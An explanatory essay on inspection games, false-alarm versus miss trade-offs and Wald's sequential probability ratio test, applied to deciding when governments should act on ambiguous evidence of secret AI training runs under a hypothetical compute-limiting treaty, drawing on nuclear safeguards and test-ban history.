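# When to Act on Evidence of a Violation: Inspection Games and Sequential Decision Models for AI Agreements

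## The choice between waiting and acting, and the terms it needs

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a contest between an inspected party, which has accepted a rule, and an inspector, which checks whether the inspected party follows it. The inspector sees only part of what goes on. The inspected party may gain from breaking the rule and will try to hide any violation. Game theorists began building these models in the early 1960s for nuclear arms control, and later authors applied them to tax audits, fare evasion and smuggling. Members of any agreement to limit AI development would have to decide whether to act on ambiguous signs of cheating or wait for better ones. Inspection games bear on that decision, as does the statistics of when to stop collecting evidence.

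Suppose two governments have agreed to stop large AI training runs. Every week each reports, job by job, what the chips in its data centers did, and power meters in the buildings give the other side an independent estimate of the total. The two figures never match exactly, but one week 6% of the computing that one government's meters imply appears in none of its declared jobs. A faulty meter, a long job recorded in the wrong week by mistake, or a secret training run could produce a gap of that size. The other government can treat the gap as a violation and respond, or it can wait for the next report, by which time any secret run will be a week further on.

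The case is hypothetical, but its reporting system comes from published proposals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes physically secured chips that would check whether declarations of computing use are accurate and add up to the total estimated from power meters. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, five of which include reports on the use of computing power. One of the most detailed is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

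This literature deals mostly with how to collect evidence. The mechanisms in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) detect violations but do not by themselves enforce compliance. Koopmanschap and Barten study only the technical means of checking, which they distinguish from the rules of an agreement and the institution that enforces them and settles disputes. Scher and colleagues list responses, from sanctions and visa bans to disrupting a forbidden project, but a list of responses does not establish how strong the evidence must be before anyone uses them.

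No agreement of this kind is in force. In September 2026 President Trump rejected a slowdown of AI development, and the executive who had proposed one conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might be out of reach (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). Later that month the two countries agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, judge that the methods of verification vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

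### Two ways to be wrong

An alarm is the inspector's decision to treat the evidence as showing a violation and start the response. Asking for an explanation or another meter reading counts as waiting. The inspected party either complies or violates, and the inspector either raises an alarm or waits, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Inspected party complies | Inspected party violates |
|---|---|---|
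| **Alarm** | False alarm, with probability α. The response falls on a party that kept its word, at a cost F. | Detection, with probability 1 − β. The response may still stop the violation. |
| **No alarm** | The agreement carries on, with probability 1 − α. | Miss, with probability β. The unanswered violation causes an extra loss M. |

Statisticians call a false alarm an error of the first kind and a miss an error of the second kind. The probability of a false alarm, α, is calculated assuming the party is compliant, and the probability of a miss assuming it is in violation. If α is 7%, a compliant party has a 7% chance of setting off an alarm, but the share of alarms that are false need not be 7%, because it also depends on how common violations are.

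In medical or biological research, convention usually fixes α, the probability of a false alarm. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, argue that convention is not an adequate basis for setting α in international inspections, because a false alarm can seriously harm both sides and the model has to count that harm explicitly. Counting it also means that the inspector's loss is no longer simply the inspected party's gain.

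Under an AI agreement, acting on a false alarm could destroy the agreement itself. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development and respond to a discovered breach by restarting it. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that keeps waiting while its rival advances gets 0.6. If a mistaken restart also ends in a race, the harm from a false alarm, F, is 1.5 (2.5 − 1.0), and the harm from a miss, M, is 0.4 (1.0 − 0.6). A false alarm then does almost four times as much harm as a miss. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so this ratio deserves little weight. Every finding in the model is also true, so the inspector never has to weigh the risk of a false alarm against the risk of a miss.

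### The trade-off between the errors

With a given test, the inspector can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. Suppose that in honest weeks the gap between metered and declared computing averages zero and follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Suppose also that a secret run would add 4 points to the gap. The inspector chooses how large a gap will trigger an alarm:

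| Alarm at a gap of | α | β | False alarms a year if the party complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.31 | 0.31 | 16 |
| 4% | 0.16 | 0.50 | 8 |
| 6% | 0.07 | 0.69 | 3.5 |
| 8% | 0.02 | 0.84 | 1.2 |

An honest party will therefore produce a gap of 6% or more three or four times a year. An inspector that raised the trigger to 8% to reduce these false alarms would still have about one a year, and it would have a five-in-six chance of missing a secret run in any given week.

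Plotted with α along the bottom and β up the side, the possible choices form a curve. It starts in the top left corner, where the inspector never raises an alarm (α = 0, β = 1), and ends in the bottom right corner, where it always does (α = 1, β = 0). The straight line between those corners is what an inspector would get by ignoring the reports and raising alarms at random. In the example the curve sags below that line. It falls steeply at first and then flattens, so the first few false alarms that the inspector is willing to tolerate buy the most detection. For normal noise of this kind the formula is

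β = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − δ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The signal strength δ is the shift that a violation causes in one observation, in standard deviations. Here δ = 1.

No other rule based on the same weekly figure can get below this curve. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, for any α, the lowest possible β comes from raising an alarm when the likelihood ratio is above some cut-off. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under a violation than under compliance. A gap of exactly 6% has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. In this example larger gaps always have larger ratios, so the best rule is to raise an alarm when the gap is big enough. This isn't true in every case. Avenhaus and Krieger work through one in which a violation raises the average and also doubles the standard deviation, and there the best rule raises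 an alarm at extreme values in both directions. If the chip reports behaved this way, an inspector would also have to worry about a week in which the declared jobs came to far more than the meters could account for.

To get a lower curve, the inspector needs a stronger signal, which better meters or more reports would provide. If the weekly errors are independent and the secret run continues throughout, averaging four weeks of reports halves the noise. At the same α of 0.07, the miss probability then drops from 0.69 to 0.31. That reduction is the reason to wait, but it delays the decision by three weeks.

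### How much time there is to decide

The breakout window is the time from the start of a violation until nobody can prevent its result. The inspector cannot use all of it, because some passes before any evidence arrives and some must remain for the response to work. The decision window is the time between these two periods.

Suppose a secret training run takes 20 weeks, each party files its report one week after the reporting week ends, and a response needs six weeks to take effect.

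| Weeks since the run began | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The secret run starts. |
| 2 | The first report that covers it arrives. |
| 14 | Last moment for an alarm that can still stop the run. |
| 20 | The run is complete. |

A 20-week run, with a reporting delay of two weeks and a response time of six, leaves a decision window of 12 weeks. Thirteen reports arrive in that window, counting those at either end. If the run needed only 10 weeks, the last useful alarm would fall in week 4 and the inspector would see three reports. Halving the breakout window therefore cuts the decision window from 12 weeks to two, because the delays stay the same. Less frequent reporting also leaves the inspector with less evidence: if reports on the 20-week run came every four weeks, only those in weeks 5, 9 and 13 would arrive in time. The inspector also does not know when the run began, so it cannot tell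 from a suspicious report whether 12 weeks remain or one.

Arms control negotiators knew of this problem. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of how to verify START, the treaty on strategic nuclear arms, which distinguished between collecting information, judging the strategic significance of cheating, and having countermeasures ready in time. Gan's similar condition for an AI pause is that the delay in detecting a secret advance plus the delay in restarting must be shorter than the time the cheating country needs to catch up with the leader. In Gan's scenario, catching up takes 12 months if the cheating starts when the pause does, 8.6 months if it starts a year later, and 5.7 months if it starts after two years, because both countries keep adding chips while they comply. A monitoring system that takes ten months to find a breach would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause,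 if restarting took less than two months, but too slow a year later.

The end of the window is partly a matter of judgment. Gan treats the moment of overtaking as the loss. But in the same scenario, if a country cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader does not respond, the cheater overtakes the leader only temporarily. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced stage of AI first. Whether that breakout succeeded depends on how valuable a temporary lead is.

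For nuclear material, the end point is more physical. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert such material to weapons, uses conversion times, the time needed to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. Avenhaus and Krieger give a conversion time of as little as a week for plutonium metal and as much as a year for uranium of low enrichment.

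The IAEA's mandate includes both "timely detection" and deterrence "by the risk of early detection", and modelers have turned each phrase into a different kind of game. In critical-time games, the inspector wins only if it detects the violation before a set moment. In playing-for-time games, the violator gains something from every day before detection. A single training run that is dangerous only once complete fits the critical-time form. Secret research that yields a little more each month looks more like playing for time, so failing to detect it early does some harm even if it is detected later.

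### Evidence, time and intent

The government facing the 6% gap has three separate questions to answer. The first is how much evidence would be enough if it had to decide today and could never look again. The answer depends on the ratio of F to M and the prior probability of a violation, and does not involve time.

The inspector can usually wait for another report before acting. Each report makes the evidence clearer but leaves less time to decide, so the same gap may justify waiting in week 3 and raising an alarm in week 13. How the required evidence should change over that time is a separate problem, which would arise even if a machine fault had caused the gap.

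Unlike a machine, however, a government reacts to the alarm rule. Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish inspection games from quality control on this basis, since quality control looks for accidental faults while an inspection game has an adversary who acts strategically. The miss probabilities above assumed a secret run that adds 4 points to the gap. A violator who knows that the alarm sounds at 6% can divert half as much, which raises the weekly miss probability from 0.69 to 0.84 but makes the run longer and gives the inspector more reports to study. It can also choose when to start, or whether to cheat at all. The inspector can then no longer estimate the probability of a violation from past frequencies, because that probability depends partly on the inspector's own rule.

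### Three phases of inspection models

Researchers took up these questions at different times. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) divides the theory's history into three phases.

From about 1961 to 1968, research on inspection games dealt with a ban on nuclear tests and focused more on strategy than on measurement errors. Melvin Dresher's 1962 model is probably the first true inspection game in the open literature. As *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes it, the inspector has to spread a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods. The inspected party can count the inspections and violates in at most one period, and the game ends if the inspector is there at the time. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) credits Dresher and Harold Kuhn with the early solution method, which treats the game as a chain of one-period games. The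 violator in these models is fully strategic, but the evidence is hardly ambiguous, because an inspector who arrives at the right time catches the violation.

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons changed the problem studied in inspection games. Inspectors under the treaty rely on material accountancy, in which they compare the amount of nuclear material recorded in a plant's books with the amount measured at the end of each accounting period. They must then decide whether measurement error can explain the difference or whether someone has lost, hidden or diverted material. The gap in the chip reports raises the same kind of question. Most work on inspection games until about 1985 dealt with this problem, and it brought statistical decision theory, with its false alarms and misses, into the games.

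After 1985, states reached agreements with a much wider scope, on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and chemical weapons, and many saw the non-proliferation system as having failed in Iraq and North Korea. Modelers began to study how the technical and political sides of verification interact. In the mid-1990s the IAEA's Additional Protocol made inspections partway through an accounting period more important, and researchers studied when those inspections should take place. Nuclear safeguards remain the main application. Avenhaus and Krieger complained in 2020 that analysts of other verification systems still used inspection games played over time less than they should.

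## How the costs of the two errors set a threshold

Suppose the government looking at the 6% gap has to decide today and will never see another report. Let p be the posterior, the probability of a violation once the government has taken the gap into account. An alarm costs F if the other party is compliant, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of an alarm is (1 − p)F. Doing nothing costs M if the other party is cheating, so its expected cost is pM. The alarm is the better choice when pM is at least as large as (1 − p)F. Rearranging gives the evidence threshold, stated as a posterior:

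p ≥ F / (F + M).

With F = 1 and M = 4, the threshold is 0.2. Doubling both costs doesn't change it, because it depends only on their ratio. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. Gan's illustrative payoffs for an AI pause, in which a false alarm costs 1.5 and a miss 0.4, would give a threshold of 0.79.

A government with a threshold of 0.2 will sometimes respond to a party that has probably kept its word. When the posterior is exactly 0.2, four alarms in five are false, and the fifth prevents just enough harm to offset the harm they cause. Raising an alarm on those terms doesn't amount to a finding of guilt. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that philosophers and statisticians have overlooked that a decision maker can act without accepting any one hypothesis when the evidence fits several. Other governments may still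 read the response as an accusation, and F should include the resulting damage.

### The same gap with two priors

The threshold can also be stated as a likelihood ratio. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of a violation after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If π is the prior, the government should raise an alarm when

likelihood ratio ≥ (F / M) × (1 − π) / π.

The last fraction is the prior odds of compliance. Nowak (2011), in *Introduction to Detection Theory*, reaches the same result by writing out the total expected cost of a test and choosing, for each possible observation, the decision that makes that total smaller. Whatever the costs and the prior, the best test compares the likelihood ratio with a threshold. Two governments with different priors should therefore agree on which reports are more suspicious, and disagree only about where to set the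 threshold.

In the weekly chip reports, with F = 1 and M = 4, the prior makes a large difference:

| | Prior of 10% | Prior of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio needed | 2.25 | 24.75 |
| Gap that triggers an alarm | 5.2% | 14.8% |
| False alarm probability α | 0.095 | 0.0001 |
| Miss probability β | 0.62 | 0.997 |
| Posterior after a 6% gap | 0.23 | 0.03 |

The 6% gap has a likelihood ratio of 2.7, which is enough to justify a response from a government that started with a prior of 10% but not from one that started with 1%. The government with the 1% prior would also miss nearly every secret run, because a single report this noisy can hardly ever outweigh so low a prior. Lowering the trigger would make its decisions worse, so it needs better meters or several weeks of reports combined.

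Both columns use a fixed prior, although the inspected party has some control over it. They also leave out the option to look again next week, which changes the threshold.

### Responses that only partly work

So far a response has averted the whole loss M. Sanctions or a diplomatic protest may only slow a secret run down. If a response averts a share ρ of the loss, a justified alarm saves ρM, and the posterior threshold becomes

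F / (F + ρM).

With F = 1 and M = 4, a response that averts half the loss needs a posterior of 0.33, and one that averts a quarter needs 0.5. Weaker responses therefore need stronger evidence, unless they also do less harm to a compliant party. Even a justified response may cost the inspector something, such as lost trade. If that cost is R, the saving falls to ρM − R. If R exceeds ρM, no evidence is strong enough to justify the response.

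*Doping, the Inspection Game, and Bayesian Monitoring* (Kirstein 2009) derives the same formula for punishment. In its model, a sports official sees an imperfect test result and decides whether to punish the athlete. The official loses L by punishing a clean athlete and gains G by punishing a guilty one, so the official should punish when the posterior probability of guilt exceeds L/(G + L). The threshold does not depend on the harm that doping does to the sport, because by the time the official decides, that harm has either happened or not, and punishment cannot undo it.

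Likewise, only the damage that a response can still prevent should lower the threshold for acting on evidence of a secret training run, however much damage the run has already done. If the run is complete and nobody can take back its result, ρ is close to zero and the threshold is close to one. A government might still respond to deter the next violation, but it would have to count that deterrence as a separate gain.

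### Fixing the false alarm rate instead

Neyman and Pearson's approach needs neither a prior nor a figure for the costs. The inspector fixes α and chooses the test with the highest detection probability among those with a false-alarm rate of at most α. At α = 0.05, the trigger in the weekly reports is a gap of 6.6%, and the inspector has a 26% chance each week of detecting a secret run.

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, described such a test as a rule of behavior. Someone who follows it will not be wrong too often in the long run, but learns nothing certain about any single case. Five years earlier, Neyman and Pearson (1928) had insisted that tests "give no final verdict." In the 1933 paper they did not say what α should be, and wrote that striking the balance between the two errors "must be left to the investigator." They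 recalled Laplace's question of how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner, and answered that it depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine and on how dangerous a freed criminal would be.

Medical trials conventionally allow a 5% probability of a false positive and 10–20% of a false negative. Manski objects that the theory of testing gives no reason for these figures. His *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) gives a hypothetical example of what can go wrong. Patients with a terminal cancer live one year on average with the existing treatment, and a new treatment will give them either four months or five years. A conventional test has a 5% chance of adopting the new treatment if it is worse, in which case each patient would lose eight months of life, and a 20% chance of rejecting it if it is better, in which case each would lose four years.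 Multiplying each probability by its loss gives an expected loss of 1/30 of a year in the first case and 4/5 of a year in the second. Swapping the two error rates would cut the larger expected loss from 4/5 to 1/5 of a year.

Real diseases show the same mismatch. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2017) used the burden of each disease to calculate the best false positive rate for American drug trials, where the standard is 2.5%. The best rate was 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which had no effective therapy, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. By these estimates, the standard was far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer.

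A fixed α does have advantages in a treaty. The parties can check it against the gaps they observe in weeks that everyone accepts as honest, and nobody has to write down the probability that a partner is cheating. The cost-ratio rule requires officials to state that probability and to say how many missed violations they would accept to avoid one wrongful response.

Choosing α commits negotiators to a judgment about the prior probability of a violation and the relative harm of the two errors, even if they never state it. A trigger at 6.6% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 3.1. For a government with a prior of 10%, that trigger is right if a miss is about three times as bad as a false alarm. With a prior of 1%, it is right only if a miss is more than 30 times as bad. Negotiators could reasonably put a fixed α in the text of an agreement, but they should first work out which priors and relative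 harms would justify it.

### A hundred sites, every week

An α that looks strict for one test can be far too loose for an inspection system. If inspectors test 100 compliant data centers every week, they run 5,200 tests a year, and at α = 0.05 they will raise about 260 false alarms, or five a week. If a secret run at one of the sites lasted all year, it would set off about 13 true alarms, so only about one alarm in 20 would be real.

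To cut false alarms to one a year in total, the inspectors need α = 1/5,200, or about 0.0002. That raises the trigger from a gap of 6.6% to 14.2% and lowers the weekly detection probability from 26% to about 0.5%. If they judged each of the 13 reports that arrive in time during a 20-week run separately, they would have a 7% chance of catching the run. To detect it in 90% of weeks at the same α, they would have to reduce the standard deviation of the honest gap from 4 points to about 0.8.

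Such a small α is also hard to verify. The 14.2% figure assumes that honest gaps follow a normal distribution far into the tail. Broken meters and misfiled jobs could easily make very large gaps more common than a normal distribution implies, and inspectors would need many thousands of honest reports to find out.

Under the cost-ratio rule, the prior for each site already reflects the number of sites. If a government thinks there is a 10% chance that one of the 100 sites hosts a secret run, and has no reason to suspect one site more than another, the prior for each is 0.1%. With F = 1 and M = 4, the likelihood ratio needed at any one site rises to about 250. People who fix α have to correct for the number of sites separately.

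Inspectors could also keep the looser trigger and use it only to decide where to ask questions. Asking for five explanations each week would be a burden, but it would not end the agreement as five rounds of sanctions would.

### When a miss would be catastrophic

The rule looks least plausible when M is enormous. Suppose a secret run could lead to a catastrophe, and a government puts M at 1,000 times F. Its posterior threshold falls to about 0.001. If its prior is 1%, it is above the threshold before it reads any report, and only strong evidence of innocence could keep it from acting. In the weekly example, it would raise an alarm unless the declared jobs exceeded the metered total by more than 7 points, so 96% of honest weeks would trigger an alarm.

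Critics can fairly object that this reasoning would justify acting on almost any suspicion. A compliant party could do almost nothing to protect itself, and would have little reason to join the agreement or stay in it. Larger estimates of M would make this problem worse, and it is hard to tell when an estimate is too large because nobody has observed such a catastrophe.

The best reply is that a wrongful response can itself be catastrophic, because it could start a war or bring down the agreement that was preventing a dangerous race. Suppose a wrongful response adds 5 percentage points to the probability of a catastrophe, while an unanswered violation adds 20 points. If C is the size of the catastrophe, F is 0.05C and M is 0.2C. The threshold is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.2) = 0.2, however large C is. Someone who thinks that advanced AI is extremely dangerous has reason to raise both F and M, because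 the danger applies both to a secret run and to the open race that would follow if a false alarm destroyed the agreement.

The threshold for acting depends on how much harm the response would do. WordDisk, an online encyclopedia, gives the example of an alarm that signals an incoming bomber with a nuclear weapon. Assuming there are plenty of fighters, sending some to inspect a false alarm does very little harm compared with missing a real bomber, so the threshold should be close to zero. The threshold for responding to a suspected training run should be similarly low if the response would do little harm and could be reversed, but it should be higher for bombing a data center.

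Each response therefore needs its own threshold. Suppose M = 100. Limited sanctions do 1 unit of harm if they are wrongful and avert 5% of the loss, while a physical attack on the site does 100 units of harm if it is wrongful and averts 90%. Sanctions are better than doing nothing once the posterior exceeds 1/(1 + 5), or 0.17. Choosing the attack over sanctions adds 99 units of harm if it is wrongful and saves 85 more if it is not, so its threshold is 99/(99 + 85), or 0.54. Economists who study crime have a related worry about very large fines, which Kirstein notes can make wrongful convictions enormously costly.

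F also depends on whether anyone can correct the mistake. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, assume that both sides can tell afterward whether an alarm was false, for example through a detailed investigation. The inspector can then lift sanctions and apologize. But nobody can reverse an attack, and it may destroy the records that would have shown whether the alarm was false.

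### Disputed costs and unknown priors

The parties to an agreement may never settle on F and M. A government that expects to be under suspicion will emphasize the harm of false alarms, and one that fears a rival's secret project will emphasize the harm of misses. Statistics cannot resolve this disagreement, because it is about how bad each error would be. Manski describes a similar division in welfare economics, where scientific evidence is used to predict a policy's likely consequences, but judging how good or bad they are depends on values.

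This disagreement may affect decisions less often than it seems to. Suppose one government thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 0.1, and another thinks the two are equally bad, which gives 0.5. Both will wait at a posterior of 0.05 and respond at 0.6. With a prior of 10%, they will disagree about gaps between 2% and 10.8%, including the 6% gap. They could still negotiate a trigger without agreeing on the costs. Isakov and colleagues argue that a cost-based method can transparently include the views of everyone with a stake in drug approval. Between governments, such a method could at least show which disagreements affect the decision, though neither government would have a drug regulator's authority to make the final choice.

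When the prior is unknown, Purdue's *Session 19*, lecture notes on radar detection, proposes a minimax test, which minimizes the expected cost under the worst prior. The expected cost is αF if the party complies and βM if it violates. Moving the trigger lowers one and raises the other, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. MIT's *Deciding Between Two Simple Hypotheses* (2015) also mentions this approach.

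With F = 1, M = 4 and a single weekly report, the two expected costs are equal when the trigger is a gap of about −0.4%. The inspector then has an expected cost of 0.54 whatever the prior is. But this guarantee requires a high false alarm rate. The inspector raises an alarm in 54% of honest weeks, as it would with a prior of 31%. Averaging four weeks of reports moves the trigger to a gap of 1.1% and nearly halves both the false alarm probability and the guaranteed cost, to 0.29.

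Minimax rules can also lead an inspector to ignore the evidence if it counts losses that it cannot prevent. Suppose a response averts only half of the loss M = 4. Even a correct alarm then leaves a loss of 2, which is more than the loss from a false alarm. The worst case is always a violation, so an inspector minimizing its worst total loss would raise an alarm whatever the report contained. The statistician Leonard Savage called this kind of rule "ultrapessimistic" in 1951 and complained that it could lead people to ignore any amount of relevant data. Manski recommends minimizing the largest regret instead, where regret is the loss that a better decision would have avoided. In this example, only the avoidable loss of 2 counts, and the trigger returns to a gap of 0.8%.

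The Purdue notes treat the minimax test as a contest with an adversary who knows the inspector's costs and picks the prior that harms the inspector most. An inspected government has some control over the prior, but it will choose what benefits itself, which may not be what harms the inspector most. A minimax rule may therefore guard against violations that nobody would want to commit.

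## How long evidence takes to accumulate

So far the government has judged either a single report or the average of a fixed number of reports, with the number chosen in advance. It could instead judge the reports as they arrive and stop once the evidence is clear enough. The statistician Abraham Wald designed a test for this in April 1943, according to *Testing randomness* (2019), and published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945).

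### Wald's sequential test

The inspector first chooses α and β. Each week it takes the natural logarithm of the new report's likelihood ratio and adds it to a running total. A report that is more probable under a violation raises the total, and one that is more probable under compliance lowers it. The inspector then compares the total with two bounds:

- At ln[(1 − β)/α] or above, it raises an alarm.
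- At ln[β/(1 − α)] or below, it clears the inspected party.
- Between the bounds, it waits for another report.

In the chip reports, a secret run adds 4 points to a gap whose standard deviation is also 4 points. The log likelihood ratio is then the gap divided by 4, minus 0.5. A 6% gap scores 1, a 2% gap scores zero, and no gap at all scores −0.5. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the bounds are 4.55 and −2.99. A secret run might produce these reports:

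| Week | Gap | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | +1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3% | +0.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | −1% | −0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 9% | +1.75 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 5% | +0.75 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 4% | +0.50 | 3.50 |
| 7 | 7% | +1.25 | 4.75: alarm |

The 6% gap provides less than a quarter of the evidence the inspector needs to raise an alarm. A single report would need a gap of just over 20% to trigger an alarm by itself.

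The evidence threshold here is a likelihood ratio of 95, meaning that the reports together must be 95 times as probable under a violation as under compliance. At that point, a government that initially put the probability of a violation at 10% would put it at 91%, and one that started at 1% would put it at 49%.

*Sequential probability ratio test*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, gives a short derivation of the bounds. If B is the likelihood ratio at the upper bound, every sequence of reports that ends in an alarm is at least B times as probable under a violation as under compliance. Summing the probabilities of these sequences gives 1 − β ≥ Bα, so B is at most (1 − β)/α. The same argument gives the lower bound.

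The two sides are equal only if the total lands exactly on a bound, and it usually overshoots, as it did in week 7. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, point out that Wald's bounds therefore guarantee only that the two error rates sum to at most α + β. In this example the worst case is an α of 0.0105 instead of 0.01, which hardly matters.

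### The information rate and the expected wait

The information rate D is the average log likelihood ratio that one report adds during a violation. For normal noise D = δ²/2, so a signal strength of δ = 1 gives 0.5 a week. At that rate the total needs about nine weeks to climb to 4.55. Wald's formula also allows for the few violations that end at the lower bound:

expected reports ≈ {(1 − β) ln[(1 − β)/α] + β ln[β/(1 − α)]} / D = 8.4.

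If the party complies, the total drifts down by 0.5 a week toward a nearer bound, and the test takes 5.8 weeks on average. A test that fixes the number of reports in advance needs [Φ⁻¹(1 − α) + Φ⁻¹(1 − β)]²/δ² reports, or 15.8, so it takes 16 weeks even when the first few reports are nearly conclusive.

No test with these error rates can average less than 8.4 weeks during a violation. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) relates a test's distance from this minimum to the spread of the overshoot, the amount by which the evidence passes a bound when the test stops. With weekly reports and Wald's bounds, overshoot lengthens the average to about 9.8 weeks and makes both errors rarer than the inspector required. Fischer and Ramdas recommend a correction by David Siegmund for simple cases like this one. It moves each bound inward by about 0.58, which brings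 the error rates back to their targets and the average back to roughly 8.4 weeks.

The sequential test thus takes 47% less time when there is a violation. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026) proved in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* that when the two error rates are equal, the saving is always between 36% and 75% and grows as the error rates get smaller. The saving is 51% when both error rates are 5%. They found no guaranteed minimum saving for unequal error rates.

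Cutting α from 0.01 to 0.001 adds only 4.4 weeks to the average wait during a violation, because the upper bound depends on the logarithm of α. A weaker signal adds far more time, because D depends on the square of δ. If δ fell to 0.5, the sequential test would take 33 weeks on average and the fixed test about 63.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with error probabilities as small needs fewer reports on average, whether the party complies or violates. The theorem requires two simple hypotheses, meaning that the inspector knows the exact probability of every possible report under compliance and under violation. The reports must be independent and follow the same distribution every week. The inspector must also be free to continue for as long as the test requires, the condition an AI agreement is least likely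 to meet.

### What four weeks can buy

Suppose the decision window holds only four reports. If the inspector waits for all n reports in a window and then decides, its detection probability is

1 − β = Φ(δ√n − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)).

The table gives this probability for windows of different lengths. The 13-report window corresponds to a 20-week secret run, and the last column assumes a signal twice as strong.

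| False alarm probability α | 1 report | 4 reports | 13 reports | 4 reports, δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9% | 37% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.05 | 26% | 64% | 98% | 99% |
| 0.10 | 39% | 76% | 99% | 99.7% |
| 0.20 | 56% | 88% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| **α needed to detect 95%** | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.025 | 0.009 |

With four reports and α = 0.01, the inspector misses almost two in three violations. To detect 95% of them, it must accept an α of 0.36, which means responding to more than a third of the compliant parties it tests. Sequential testing does not avoid this tradeoff. Wald's bounds suit an inspector who can keep waiting, and with the same error targets as before, his test would have raised an alarm by week four for fewer than one in five violations, about half as often as the fixed test with α = 0.01.

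With a short window, the inspector must therefore choose between more false alarms and more missed violations. The inspector can use the cost-ratio rule to make this choice. For a government with a false alarm cost of F = 1, a missed violation cost of M = 4 and a 10% prior probability of a violation, the best trigger is an average gap of 2.8% over the four weeks. This trigger has an 8% probability of a false alarm and a 72% probability of detecting a violation.

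A stronger signal makes the choice easier. Doubling δ raises D from 0.5 to 2, so each report carries as much information as four did before. The fixed test then needs four weeks instead of 16, and the sequential test about two instead of eight. To double δ, the inspector would have to halve the standard deviation of the honest gap to 2 points, or get four independent measurements of each week's computing instead of one.

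Negotiators who know roughly how long a breakout would take could use that time to work out how good the meters need to be. *A Neutrino Detector Design for Safeguarding Small Modular Reactors* (2023) takes this approach to designing a reactor monitor. It sets α at 0.05 and β at 0.1, aims to detect a diversion within 30 days so that inspectors have ample time to follow up, and uses these goals to determine the detector's size and depth.

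### Errors that repeat

All of these figures assume that each week's error is independent of the last. But a meter that reads high this week because of hot weather will probably read high next week too. If the correlation is 0.5 between neighboring weeks and halves with each additional week of separation, 16 reports carry only as much information as about six independent ones. An inspector that overlooks this and keeps its 16-week trigger will have a false alarm probability of 8%, rather than the 1% it expects.

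Correlation between reports also invalidates parts of Wald's theory. According to the Encyclopedia article, his inequalities for the errors still hold for dependent data if the inspector computes the likelihood ratio correctly, but his formulas for the expected wait do not. The proof that his test is optimal also fails. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) describes a weaker result that the statistician Tze Leung Lai proved in 1981. If the average log likelihood ratio per report settles down quickly enough, Wald's test is still close to the best possible as both errors approach zero. This result is more useful to an inspector with a long series of reports than to one with four.

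Correlation between sites can reduce the number of observations needed. If hot weather raises the readings at two data centers equally, subtracting one from the other removes the shared error. *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Multiple Testing Procedures for Correlated Normal* (2023) reports that the average number of observations falls as the correlation between data streams rises, although correlation can also make other methods of controlling false alarms unreliable.

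### Bias that more data cannot remove

The extreme case is an error that never changes. Suppose the power meters always overstate computing by 1 percentage point. For tests designed for α = 0.01, the false alarm probability is then 9% over 16 weeks and 37% over 64 weeks. The longer test does worse because averaging shrinks the random noise but not the bias, so the bias is more likely to trigger a false alarm.

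American claims of Soviet cheating on nuclear tests rested partly on a bias of this kind. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and American analysts estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves recorded far away. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) explains that the rock under the Nevada test site weakens these waves more than the rock under the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk. A Soviet test therefore registered about 0.45 magnitude units higher than an equal American one, enough to make it look three to four times as large. In 1977 the US government adopted a correction of only 0.2. By Evernden and Marsh's formula, the remaining 0.25 would make a 150-kiloton test look like one of about 310 kilotons.

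The random error in the average magnitude of the five largest explosions was 0.018. Recordings from more stations could have reduced that error, but not the bias of 0.25. A second type of seismic wave, which travels along the surface and is barely affected by the difference in rock, exposed the bias.

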